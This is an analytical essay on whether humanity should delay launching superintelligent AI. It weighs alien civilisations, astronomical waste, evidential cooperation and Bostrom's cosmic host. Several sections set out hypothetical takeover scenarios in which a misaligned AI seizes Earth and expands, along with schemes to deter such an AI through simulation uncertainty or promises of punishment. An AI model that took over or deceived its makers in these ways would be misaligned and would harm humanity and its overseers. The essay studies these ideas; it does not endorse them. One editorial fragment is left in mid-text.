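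*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter (2026)* argues that machines could expand without visibly changing the galaxies they occupy. If so, seeing nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is there. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their model would still apply, but they could no longer use the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion.

Cook's objection is more serious, because he could not reproduce their main result. His objection depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all possible observers, so a universe with many observers like you is more probable to begin with. On this assumption, Cook is almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations in our future. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at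 random only from the observers who actually exist, and he is about 85% confident that we will never meet any.

The second result depends heavily on whether long-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues need planets around these stars to be habitable, since otherwise humanity is not especially early. Cook calculates that they probably are not. If we knew that they were, he says, the self-sampling assumption would also favour many grabby civilisations. Hanson published a reply. In the forum discussion, Cook maintained that Hanson's reasoning contains an error but conceded that his own starting assumption about the number of hard steps had been naive.

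Our estimate of whether other civilisations are within reach depends partly on astronomical evidence, which may improve, and partly on a dispute about probability that philosophers have not settled.

### Who would settle our share?

If we never launch, other civilisations may eventually reach some of the space that we would have settled first. To compare launching with never launching, we need to know how much of that space they would reach, not just that they exist.

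Maxime Riché's civ-saturation hypothesis is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he draws on two earlier sets of estimates. Lukas Finnveden calculated in 2019 that, on average, a civilisation from Earth would be the first to reach only about 5% of our reachable universe. If it never set out, others would eventually settle 64% of that space, and 36% would stay empty. Riché derives a higher figure from Cook's simulations, in which others would take at least 84%.

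In a simple displacement model by Riché, civilisations are scattered at random through space, all start at the same moment, and expand at the speed of light. If *D* is the average number of civilisations in a volume the size of our reachable universe, the chance that none of them can reach a given place is *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>. So if we drop out, others can still reach a share 1 − *e*<sup>−*D*</sup> of the places we could have reached.

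| Civilisations per reachable universe (*D*) | Places at least one can reach | Places two or more can reach | Places none can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.33 | 28% | 4% | 72% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 5% |

The universe goes from almost empty to nearly full within a narrow range of civilisation densities. With one civilisation per hundred reachable universes, almost everything we left unused would stay unused, but with three per reachable universe, others would use nearly all of it. Real civilisations don't all start at once, and those that start late get less, but this sharp transition explains why a modest disagreement about how common civilisations are can reverse the conclusion.

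The 64% and 84% are averages over many possible universes, weighted by how much our decision matters in each, not probabilities that the hypothesis is true. The weights depend on which decision theory one uses. Under causal decision theory, our choice matters most in universes where we are nearly alone and could determine a great deal, and Riché finds the hypothesis mostly incorrect. Evidential decision theory also counts the choices of our exact copies, so universes with more civilisations, and therefore more copies of us, get more weight. This holds until the universes are so crowded that hardly anyone in them would see an empty sky.

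Riché suggests that someone undecided between the two theories should act mostly on the evidential one, because it implies that our decisions affect much more. He admits that this is not fully rigorous. It could also lead someone to act on a theory they think unlikely merely because it makes the stakes larger, which many people would regard as a fault in the method.

Other considerations raise or lower the share. Earth should remain habitable for another one or two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here after us and settle the same galaxies. But stars burn out, so civilisations that arrive later would find less to use.

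Even if other civilisations settled everything we left, the value lost would depend on what they did with it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out a companion "civ-similarity hypothesis", that humanity's spacefaring civilisation would produce about as much value as the others. Whether this is true depends on one's values as well as on the aliens. Both hypotheses would have to be true for never launching to lose almost no value.

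### The price of waiting

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) is the classic statement of what a civilisation loses by delaying. Most starlight now goes unused, and a mature civilisation could use that energy to support people. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With advanced technology, each could power about 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup> human minds at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer lives. His lower estimate, for people who doubt that computers can have minds, assumes ten billion biological humans per star and gives more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

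Despite the size of these numbers, Bostrom argues against hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could provide, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Waiting also loses galaxies, because the expansion of space continually carries them out of reach. Cook calculates that if humanity expands at half the speed of light, a delay of 100 years loses about 0.0000019% of the volume it could reach, or about one part in five billion per year. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. A year's delay takes one light-year off a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, the fraction of the volume lost is about three times the fraction of the radius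 lost, or one part in 5.5 billion. Slower probes lose the same fraction of a smaller volume. For probes near the speed of light, the loss is about four galaxies a year out of 20 billion. Cook points out that even this may overstate the loss, because galaxies come in clusters with little of use between them.

A civilisation loses more by delaying if it has neighbours, because they take some of the space it would have reached. Suppose expanding civilisations surround us and all of them would meet us in 200 million years, the early end of Hanson and colleagues' range. If we start a year late, each border ends up half a year's travel closer to us. Ignoring the expansion of space, each year of delay then loses us about one part in 130 million of our volume, some forty times as much as without neighbours. A century's delay would still lose us less than one part in a million. Somebody else would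 get that space, so from an impartial point of view much of this isn't a loss.

The passage of time gives people who want as many good lives as possible little reason to oppose delay. It matters far more to people who care chiefly about those now alive. Bostrom notes that they must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives. A permanent delay would be a disaster by either standard.

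### Comparing the three options

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose the region of space that a civilisation from Earth would reach first is worth 1 if a launch goes well, and 0 if it goes badly, because the AI then takes the region and makes nothing of value there. A launch now has a 40% chance of going well, and a launch after a proper delay has an 80% chance. If we never launch, others settle half the region and use it half as well as we would, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. There is a 20% risk that the delay becomes permanent. The loss from the delay itself is too small to affect these figures.

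- Launching now scores 0.40.
- Delaying scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.69.
- Never launching scores 0.25.

Delay wins comfortably. To see how secure its lead is, let *a* be the chance that a launch now goes well, *b* the chance that a later one does, *q* the risk that the delay becomes permanent, and *v* the value of the region if we never launch. Delaying is worth (1 − *q*)*b* + *qv*. As long as *v* is less than *a*, and *a* less than *b*, it beats launching now until *q* reaches

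(*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *v*).

With the figures above, the limit is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. If nobody else would use the region, *v* is zero and the limit falls to 50%. The limit is higher with neighbours because they would still use some of the stars if our delay became permanent.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fourth row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Launch now | Delay | Never launch | Delay beats launching now until the risk of permanence reaches |
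|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Nobody else would use the region | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0 | 50% |
| Others settle 84% of it | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.42 | no limit |
| Others settle 84% and use it as well as we would | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | no limit |
| A later launch goes well with probability 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 40% |
| A launch now goes well with probability 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 18% |
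| The risk of permanence is 80% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 73% |
| A bad launch is worth −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.25 | no limit |
| A bad AI destroys us but never leaves Earth | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 50% |

Launching now comes out ahead in two rows, in one because it is already fairly safe and in the other because the delay will probably never end. People who favour speed would most need to establish these two claims. If waiting did not improve the odds of a safe launch, any risk that the delay becomes permanent would make waiting the worse choice.

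If others would settle 84% of the region and use it half as well as we would, never launching, which amounts to a permanent delay, is slightly better than launching now. If they would use it as well as we would, never launching is the best option. Riché draws a related conclusion for people who want to improve the distant future. If other civilisations are about as good as ours, ensuring that humanity survives to settle space becomes 84% less important relative to ensuring that whatever it sends out is good.

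In the last row, a failed AI wipes out humanity but never expands, so others can still move in after a bad launch, just as they can if we never launch. Neighbours then soften both kinds of failure equally, and the limit returns to 50%, the same as in an empty universe. So neighbours strengthen the case for delay only if a bad AI would take space from them or harm them in some other way. It seems reasonable to assume that it would take space, because an AI capable of overpowering humanity probably could expand, and for most aims it would have reason to.

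The example treats a civilisation as a single decision-maker, although in a race a careful developer's delay may only let a worse one launch first. It also measures value to the neighbours and value to us on one scale. There are no data for the figures that matter most, which are the two chances of success and the risk of permanence. Still, with the other inputs as above, delay stays ahead for any risk of permanence between zero and almost three quarters.

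### Could warnings or promises protect the neighbours instead?

If the main worry is what a bad AI would do to other civilisations, perhaps we could protect them without delaying AI. One proposal is to send them a radio message warning that a dangerous AI might soon take over Earth, and advising them never to run or build anything based on a signal from here until they have verified who sent it. Existing transmitters, such as those that communicate with distant spacecraft, could send the message to nearby stars or to the Andromeda galaxy.

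A warning would arrive well before a fleet of probes. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light would arrive some 600,000 years after a message sent on the same day. Hostile signals travel as fast as the warning, so they would arrive later only by the time between the broadcast and the launch. That might be enough, as the advice is simple to follow. But because this lead depends on when the launch happens, the warning works better together with a delay than as a replacement for one.

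But probably nobody would hear the warning. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a forum post that favours sending messages, estimates that our radio signals stay legible for at most a few hundred light-years. On Hanson and colleagues' estimates, even the whole galaxy is unlikely to contain another active civilisation at present. Any listeners within range would probably be much older than we are and already know the danger. If the launch then went well, those who had heard the warning would have reason to distrust everything a friendly Earth told them afterwards.

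Supporters reply that the broadcast is meant to influence the AI on Earth, which would have less to gain from seizing control if another civilisation might have heard it. The AI would have to wait for light to travel out and back before it could be sure that nobody had. This could work in principle, but the effect would be slight, because an AI capable of taking over the planet could work out how faint the signal was and how empty the galaxy seems to be.

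The post on cooperating with aliens suggests adding a promise. Humanity would send out everything it knows about making AIs share their makers' values, and would announce how its own AI, if it turned out well, would treat the AIs it met. Humanity's AI would oppose any AI that did not share its makers' values. It would share the universe with an AI that did, provided its makers had heard the promise and made the same one. It would oppose even a well-behaved AI whose makers had heard the promise and declined to make it.

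A civilisation could promise to punish any AI it meets that has betrayed its makers. Because an AI might one day meet a much larger power that had made this promise, it could do better by giving its makers a decent share from the start. The threat could be substantial, since a civilisation that expands in all directions holds a volume proportional to the cube of the time it has been expanding. One that had been expanding for twice as long would have eight times the resources. If other civilisations made the same promise, it would protect us too, because an AI that took over Earth would risk being punished by them.

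However, this is a seriously flawed way to protect neighbours. Only a civilisation whose own launch went well can keep the promise, so it does nothing to stop the AI that we would be warning others about, unless enough of them have made the promise too. The scheme also relies on inspecting the source code of an alien AI, which might have spent a billion years preparing for the inspection. If the threat fails to deter, keeping the promise means a war between superintelligences, or deliberately creating what the other AI most dislikes. The third rule would direct this even at people whose only offence was not signing, which a civilisation that delayed out of concern for its neighbours could hardly want.

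Some supporters of the warning favour a milder version without the threat of war, in which we promise only to treat an AI better if it treated its makers well. This seems harmless and requires little of us. But the promise would have to survive in the values of whatever AI we launched, so it would belong in a good launch plan but could not replace one.

The post questions whether the scheme is feasible and suggests that humanity might need a well-aligned superintelligence just to send the message. The message would also contain little at the moment, because developers are far from knowing how to align a superintelligence. As a fallback, the post argues that making the promise could help even if nobody receives it, because it would be some evidence that other civilisations make the same promise. This requires that civilisations can cooperate without ever making contact.

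## Can civilisations that never meet cooperate by holding back?

Waiting might help civilisations that we can never contact. Suppose one of them is deciding whether to launch an AI that it doesn't understand. We can't warn it or bargain with it. But if its members think about the decision much as we do, our choice is evidence about theirs, as in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of oneself. If we would rather they waited, we may have a reason to wait ourselves.

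### Oesterheld's argument

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) is the founding work on this kind of cooperation. It starts with a game from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives each of the others $2, while answering D gives the player herself $5. The letter says that the twenty think in similar ways about strange problems like this one. Each cares only about her own bank balance.

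A participant gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the other nineteen do. But if all twenty answer C, they get $38 each, compared with $5 each if they all answer D. Oesterheld recommends C, because a participant who answers C should expect more of the others to do the same.

The others need not be copies of her. Suppose her answering C rather than D raises the probability that each of the others answers C by *r*. Then C is worth an expected 19 × $2 × *r*, or $38*r*, and costs her $5, so she should choose it if *r* is above about 0.13. With a thousand participants, the threshold would be only 0.0025.

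This way of reasoning rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have so much other evidence about people that our own choice adds little. So it gives rival AI companies hardly any new reason to trust each other. It matters more for strangers we can't observe, and Oesterheld extends it to them roughly as follows.

1. The universe is probably large enough to contain a great many agents, some of whom think about such decisions as we do.
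2. If we choose to help agents with other values, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose to help too.
3. Those agents have various values, and many of them care about what happens in places they will never reach.
4. So each of them can expect to do better, by its own standards, if it gives weight to the values of the others.

An agent that cares only about reducing suffering might live in a region where hardly any is left. It could reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 by its own standards, or create a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents that value such things. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art might have all the art it wants, but its region might also have wars and wild animals in pain, and it could relieve that suffering with little effort. Both agents gain a great deal if each uses its spare resources for what the other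 wants. An agent that cared only about its own planet couldn't take part, since nothing that happens elsewhere could benefit it.

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which score each outcome by how good it is by an agent's standards. He sets the weights so that everyone gains equally from the compromise if everyone adopts it. Each agent does whatever raises the sum most where it lives, so it doesn't have to divide its efforts evenly between all the values.

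This kind of cooperation doesn't require anyone to return a favour to the agent that did it. We may have reason to help agents who could never help us, because we may resemble others who can help us but whom we can't help. But the recipients must be cooperators too, since on this reasoning nobody gains from helping those who would never take part.

We know very little about the utility functions in the sum. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about them, for instance from how biological and cultural evolution shape values. Meanwhile he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants cooperate with distant agents, whose values they will be better able to discover. The most important step may be ensuring that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

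### Applying the argument to a launch

Say that launching now would gain our values 10. A hasty launch by another civilisation would cost our values 30, perhaps because its AI would wipe out younger civilisations or create a great deal of suffering. Let *r* be how much our launching raises the probability that they launch:

*r* = P(they launch, given that we launch) − P(they launch, given that we wait).

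Launching is then worth 10 − 30*r* more than waiting, so we should wait if *r* exceeds one third. For example, if the probability that they launch is 80% given that we do and 40% given that we don't, *r* is 0.4 and we should wait.

A correlation as high as one third with a single alien civilisation seems unlikely, but there may be many civilisations, and the effects of their launches add up. With *N* of them, each having correlation *r* with us, launching is worth 10 − 30*Nr*. If *r* is only 0.001, 334 civilisations are enough to make waiting better.

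| Other civilisations | *r* for each | Value to us of each launch elsewhere | Value of launching compared with waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −30 | −5 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.2 | −30 | +4 | Launch |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −30 | −20 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −5 | +5 | Launch |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | +30 | +40 | Launch |

In the last row, each civilisation would welcome the others' launches, so the same reasoning favours launching rather than holding back, because cooperating means doing what the others would want. We should then launch even if our launch made things 10 worse by our own values, since the launches elsewhere would still leave us 20 better off.

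Some real launches would presumably go well and others badly. If a hasty launch elsewhere is worth 20 to us when it goes well and −30 when it goes badly, its average value is zero when 60% go well. If more than 60% go well, the correlation between our choice and other civilisations' choices is a reason to launch. If the share is far enough below 60% and there are enough civilisations, the correlation is a reason to wait. We can't work out which side of 60% we are on from the strength of the correlation.

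So far I've left out, or rather the calculation has, the civilisations that share our values.

 Their hasty launches would gain our values 10 each, just as ours would, and our launching makes theirs more likely too. Let *S* be the number of civilisations with our values and *D* the number with different values, and let *r*<sub>S</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> be our correlation with each kind. Launching is then worth

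10(1 + *S* *r*<sub>S</sub>) − 30 *D* *r*<sub>D</sub>.

When there are many civilisations, our own launch barely affects the total, and we should wait if 3*D* *r*<sub>D</sub> is greater than *S* *r*<sub>S</sub>. If 1% of civilisations share our values, waiting is better unless we correlate with them more than 297 times as strongly as with the rest. If half of them do, the threshold is three times. The strength of the correlations doesn't matter as long as their ratio stays the same.

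Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, reach the same conclusion about ratios with a model of generosity among a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth divided evenly among everyone's values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Your values then receive about $21 in total if you produce only for them and about $30 if you cooperate, with nearly all of the $30 coming from agents who don't share them.

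With these figures, cooperating stops being worthwhile once your choice gives about 2.9 times as much evidence about agents who share your values as about the others. That limit is far lower than 297, although 1% of agents share your values in both cases. It is lower because a gift divided among everyone leaves very little for any one set of values, whereas the launch example assumes that every hasty launch harms us by the full 30, like pollution that harms everyone at once. If a bad launch really is that bad by most values, this kind of reasoning supports restraint more easily than generosity.

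Correlation could also reduce how much space a civilisation loses by delaying. Normally, one that starts expanding a year late loses some to its neighbours. But if its neighbours reason the same way and also delay by a year, the borders don't change.

### Delay, or a more cooperative AI?

Most people who have worked out what evidential cooperation implies for AI don't recommend delay. Nguyen and Aldred conclude that it may be important to build AIs that cooperate with other value systems, whether or not the AIs share our values. Many distant agents would probably benefit from that, even if we can't tell who they are or exactly what they want. Nguyen and Aldred add the qualification "insofar as we build AGI at all", which leaves open whether and when to build AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's.

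Lukas Finnveden (2023, *Implications of ECL*) thinks later generations will be better placed to act on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because they will know more about what others value and will be deciding what to do with the galaxies. It therefore matters that humanity becomes philosophically competent before then.

Some mistakes could be hard to undo. For instance, people might rush into commitments to gain a better bargaining position, or learn too much too early. An agent who follows evidential decision theory can only "influence" things it hasn't yet found out, so if we already knew what a distant civilisation had done, our choice could no longer be evidence about it.

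For the present, Finnveden draws several conclusions about AI and other civilisations.

- We should plausibly care more about how an AI from Earth would treat alien civilisations. He estimates that efforts to make a misaligned AI treat them better could be 1.5 to 10 times as valuable as they would otherwise seem.
- Work on giving AIs the values their makers intend remains about as important as before. It could also be worth building AIs so that, if they turn out misaligned, they still have some good inclinations. But he finds it difficult to tell which changes would help.
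- Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less important, because aliens would settle some of the space we left. He doubts that its importance falls by half, since part of that space would stay empty and he would be surprised if we should give a random alien's values more than half the weight of our own.

None of these conclusions is an argument for waiting, but one of Finnveden's examples comes closer. In it, two factions on Earth disagree about what the universe should contain, and a supporter of one faction can either fight the other or work on something both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. If she works on the shared goal, that is evidence that a distant supporter of the other faction, in the mirror image of her situation, does the same. This seems like a reason not to race, but Finnveden doesn't think it applies well to competition between AI companies,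 or between the United States and China, because they aren't mainly fighting about what the universe should contain.

Still, the advice to build a cooperative AI gives some indirect support for delay. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI would cooperate with strangers, especially if it had rejected its makers' values, and a delay could give researchers more time to find out. A permanent delay wouldn't help, because there would be no AI to cooperate.

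In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly made superintelligence reasons that an older and stronger one probably exists somewhere, so it simulates the other and negotiates with it. They agree that the stronger will spare the weaker, and that both will leave alone any planet whose inhabitants might one day build a superintelligence. The second part of the bargain is hard to defend because, as one reader objected, an AI that is negotiating already exists, so it can't make its own past safer by sparing those planets.

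### Would our successor have been generous to us?

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what its makers want, would be morally valuable. He would call such an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

Christiano questioned the feeling some people have that we should wish our AI descendants well whatever they do, as parents do with children. He thought one might just as well compare them to a company such as PepsiCo, spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. But he didn't conclude that every unaligned AI would be worthless. He found the golden rule compelling, even towards aliens, and proposed a thought experiment that gives it a precise meaning.

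Christiano considered a plan in which we simulate the evolution of life on a planet until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its people the real world and hand them control. Because they would run on computers and think much faster than we do, they might face less danger than we would in building a superintelligence. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, and some version of it would receive another world. Christiano thought this much better than every civilisation accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

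A selfish civilisation could, however, keep its own world and still receive somebody else's. To prevent this, he proposes testing the simulated civilisation before letting it out. We would watch what its members did when they faced our choice, and hand over control only if they would have handed it over to others. Generous civilisations would then exchange worlds with each other, while selfish ones would face their own risks without this help. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the procedure would require about ten times the resources.

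This lets a civilisation inspect the other instead of guessing how correlated their decisions are. It may even give a causal decision theorist a reason to be generous, because we can't be sure that we aren't the simulated civilisation, and if we are, being generous gets us out of the simulation.

But the inspection is hard to carry out. A critic of the idea pointed out that a civilisation's decision may depend on simulations it runs itself, so we would have to predict the result without running everything. Doing that for an alien society might be as difficult as aligning an AI. The test is also circular, because a generous civilisation is one that hands control only to civilisations that are generous in the same sense. In support of the idea, Christiano suggested that we might learn enough from the small groups that make the crucial decisions.

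He never meant the scheme as a practical way to build an AI. He guessed that finding good successors could recover about 25% of the value we would lose by building unaligned AI, and said that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before doing anything irreversible. That is also a reason to delay handing over the universe if we can't yet tell a good successor from a bad one.

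### How strong is the correlation?

A causal decision theorist will reject this calculation, because launching gains us 10 whatever the distant civilisation does. Oesterheld argues that causal agents would rewrite themselves to follow a different decision theory if they expected to face certain problems of this kind. This may be a reason to design an AI that isn't a causal decision theorist, but it doesn't show that someone who must decide today should abandon causal decision theory.

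*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) offers another reply, for an altruist who is unsure which theory of choice is right. When the theories disagree, it argues, she should consider both how probable she thinks each one is and how much is at stake under it. Correlated agents elsewhere raise the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. If there are enough of them, she should act on the evidential theory even if she thinks the causal one is considerably more likely.

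To apply the wager to the launch, let *c* be our credence in the evidential theory. Our own launch is worth 10 under both theories, and we subtract 30*Nr* only under the evidential theory. On balance, we should wait if 30*cNr* is greater than 10. With a credence of 10%, *Nr* has to exceed 3.3, instead of 0.33 if we were certain of the theory, so ten times as many civilisations are enough to make up for our doubts.

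Someone who distrusts such reasoning can object that the two theories have no common scale for comparing their stakes. The wager also lets the theory with the largest numbers win, and critics may object to Riché's similar advice for the same reason. In an infinite universe the totals are infinite however small *r* is, so we would first need a way to compare them. Even someone who accepts the wager has agreed only to use the evidential theory, and still has to find out whether waiting is better under that theory.

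Cooperation between civilisations that never meet depends on whom we correlate with. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a key reason to doubt that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences too. Jim made the same case earlier in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, but now considers DiGiovanni's version better.

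This objection targets the ratio of the two correlations, which decides the matter in both models above. Finnveden gives reasons on both sides. The argument for cooperating looks much the same whatever one's values are, so accepting it should be evidence that people with other values will accept it too. But most of what we know about how people respond to such arguments comes from people's behaviour, and our own behaviour may be the strongest evidence about people who resemble us, including in their values. He roughly guesses that his choices provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own.

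If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would be ten. Restraint would still be worthwhile in the launch example if 1% of civilisations were on our side, since the limit on the ratio is then 297. It wouldn't be worthwhile if half of them were, and neither would the generosity in Nguyen and Aldred's model. Nguyen believes the real correlations are good enough for cooperation, but Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio highly contested and a large source of uncertainty.

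Another reason to think that human deliberation is evidence about relatively few agents is that, if we wait because of this argument, our choice is evidence mainly about civilisations that have also considered it. A civilisation whose companies launch because they fear losing a race isn't weighing the argument, so our restraint is weak evidence of what those companies do. Unfortunately, those are the launches we would most like to prevent. In a big enough universe there would still be many reflective civilisations, but they are probably the least likely to launch carelessly anyway.

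Nguyen and Aldred point out a related difficulty: misaligned superintelligences may have the most power to benefit us, but they are so unlike us that our decisions can hardly correlate with theirs. Close copies of us would decide much as we do, but they have less power and would mostly do what we wanted anyway.

Even if the correlation is good enough, we still don't know what the other civilisations want. Some broad guesses seem reasonable. Agents interested in this kind of cooperation probably want more resources and more opportunities to trade, and they are more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about the traditional family. Nguyen and Aldred expect better guesses in the future, when people may have met aliens, built advanced AI or simply thought for longer. We can't leave the guessing to others, because agents who predictably fail to benefit anyone give nobody a reason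 to cooperate with them.

We could decide whether to launch without knowing other civilisations' values in detail, if we knew whether they would, on the whole, prefer a civilisation in our position to wait. Even that is uncertain, since some might prefer a careless superintelligence to none. But they would have less reason to object to a short delay than to a launch that ruined what they cared about.

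Other civilisations may also be in different situations. One might have a single government and no race to build AI, and another might have no neighbours or consist entirely of AIs. Nguyen and Aldred answer this with an example of three agents who know they think alike.

| Agent | If it keeps | If it gives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A gets $1 | B gets $4 |
| B | B gets $1 | C gets $5 |
| C | C gets $2 | A gets $7 |

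No two of them can exchange favours, and they give in different ways. A claps its hands, B whirs an antenna and C stamps a wheel. But each can describe its choice as keeping or giving, and all three are better off if all give. If A gives, C probably gives too, and A receives $7 instead of the $1 it could have kept.

In the same way, civilisations in different situations might all have to choose between a policy of acting considerately towards others and a policy of acting only for themselves. This reply is weak because such a broad description no longer mentions waiting. Being considerate might lead one civilisation to delay an AI that would seize its neighbours' galaxies, and another to promptly launch an AI that would rescue its neighbours. Our restraint would then be evidence that other civilisations act considerately, but not necessarily that they hold back.

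I think is not how a report should put it, but the balance seems clear enough:

 evidential cooperation can add to a case for waiting that rests on other grounds, but it is too uncertain to carry the case alone.

### Would wiser civilisations insure careless ones?

Cooperation without contact might also make carelessness less dangerous. Civilisations whose launches went well could reward the AIs of those whose launches went badly for sparing their makers. David Matolcsi describes how this could work in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

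If humanity one day has an aligned superintelligence and many galaxies, it uses a small fraction of them to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool a young AI. If an AI takes over in one of them but leaves the humans alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe; otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

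Now suppose a real AI takes over the real Earth but can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it spares the humans, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare the humans when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* is above 1/11.

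Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had argued against earlier versions of the idea, and he has several objections to this one. He doubts that there would be enough survivors to supply the resources needed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, and humanity might succeed in some and fail in others. But Soares suspects that our success or failure is already largely settled. If success were 75 coin flips away, he argues, only one branch in 2<sup>75</sup> would succeed, and its inhabitants could hardly give each failed branch a single star even if they gave up everything. If they could reach 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, they would have about a twentieth of a star for each failed branch.

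Matolcsi replies that our chances of success can't be that small, and that the branches need not begin today. Histories that split from ours 200 years ago could have turned out very differently, and the successful ones could give up resources on behalf of the others.

Soares also thinks the survivors would have trouble guessing what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the simulators offer planets, which an AI can use for nearly any purpose. Soares also thinks survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Matolcsi says that he would contribute some of his own resources, and that a few people who felt the same way would be enough.

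The scheme could include other species. In a discussion with Soares, supporters of insurance proposed that all civilisations with similar prospects form a pool before any of them knows how its launch will turn out. If each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources and 15% survive, each failed civilisation gets the equivalent of about 3,500 galaxies. If only 0.1% survive, it gets about 20. An AI might spare one planet for far less than that.

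Soares compared this to asking people to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The supporters answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten. But Soares argued that competent civilisations would notice their competence and look for a better deal, such as insuring against the ways they themselves nearly failed. He also thought the members' failures might be so closely correlated that almost all would fail together, leaving almost no survivors to help the rest. He did accept that some survivors would probably rescue branches of their own history, and that insurance might work to a small extent.

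If such a pool existed, its members might take more risks, as insured people sometimes do. A civilisation that relied on the pool would have evidence that similar civilisations were relying on it too, so fewer of them would survive to contribute. That alone wouldn't make the pool fail, because on the figures above even one survivor in a thousand could contribute generously. People who cared only about keeping Earth inhabited might therefore have somewhat less reason to be careful, if they were confident that the scheme would work.

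But the insurance covers very little. Matolcsi warns against complacency, because even if Earth were saved, losing the rest of the reachable universe would be a huge tragedy for anyone who wanted to do something good with it. Many people on Earth could also die during the takeover. And the AI would promise only to spare humans, so it could still conquer everything else within reach, including any planets inhabited by others.

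## Is there a cosmic host, and could it have norms that bind us?

Evidential cooperation treats distant civilisations as equals that may reason as we do. The members of Bostrom's cosmic host would be far more powerful than we are, and he thinks we may have reason to obey their rules as well as to exchange favours with them. If he is right, those rules partly determine whether a civilisation may launch a superintelligence.

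### Where the idea comes from

The cosmic host first appears in Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft on the origins of morality. In his account, people learn to predict what will make others angry with them, and groups gradually settle on shared rules, with powerful or prestigious members having more say. Many people then come to care about the rules for their own sake. He takes a society's moral norms to be the rules that would describe what its members praise and blame if their views were slightly corrected, for instance if they dropped plainly false beliefs.

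Communities also sit inside larger ones. Members of a profession follow its code, but they also live under the norms of their country and perhaps those of humanity. Bostrom conjectures that this nesting continues beyond humanity and that the outermost norms are those of the cosmic host. The host would presumably have superintelligence and plenty of time, so it may already have done moral thinking that we couldn't finish in a million years.

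Bostrom argues that even such remote norms could be relevant to people on Earth, using the example of a worker whom only a junior manager can affect. She still has a reason to find out what the senior manager wants, because the senior manager's wishes influence what the junior manager does. But junior managers know their superiors and take instructions from them, whereas no government has knowingly heard from a cosmic host, which weakens the comparison. Bostrom adds that someone accused of breaking a local rule can appeal to a higher one, but concedes that the appeal will probably fail if it needs more than a little idealisation.

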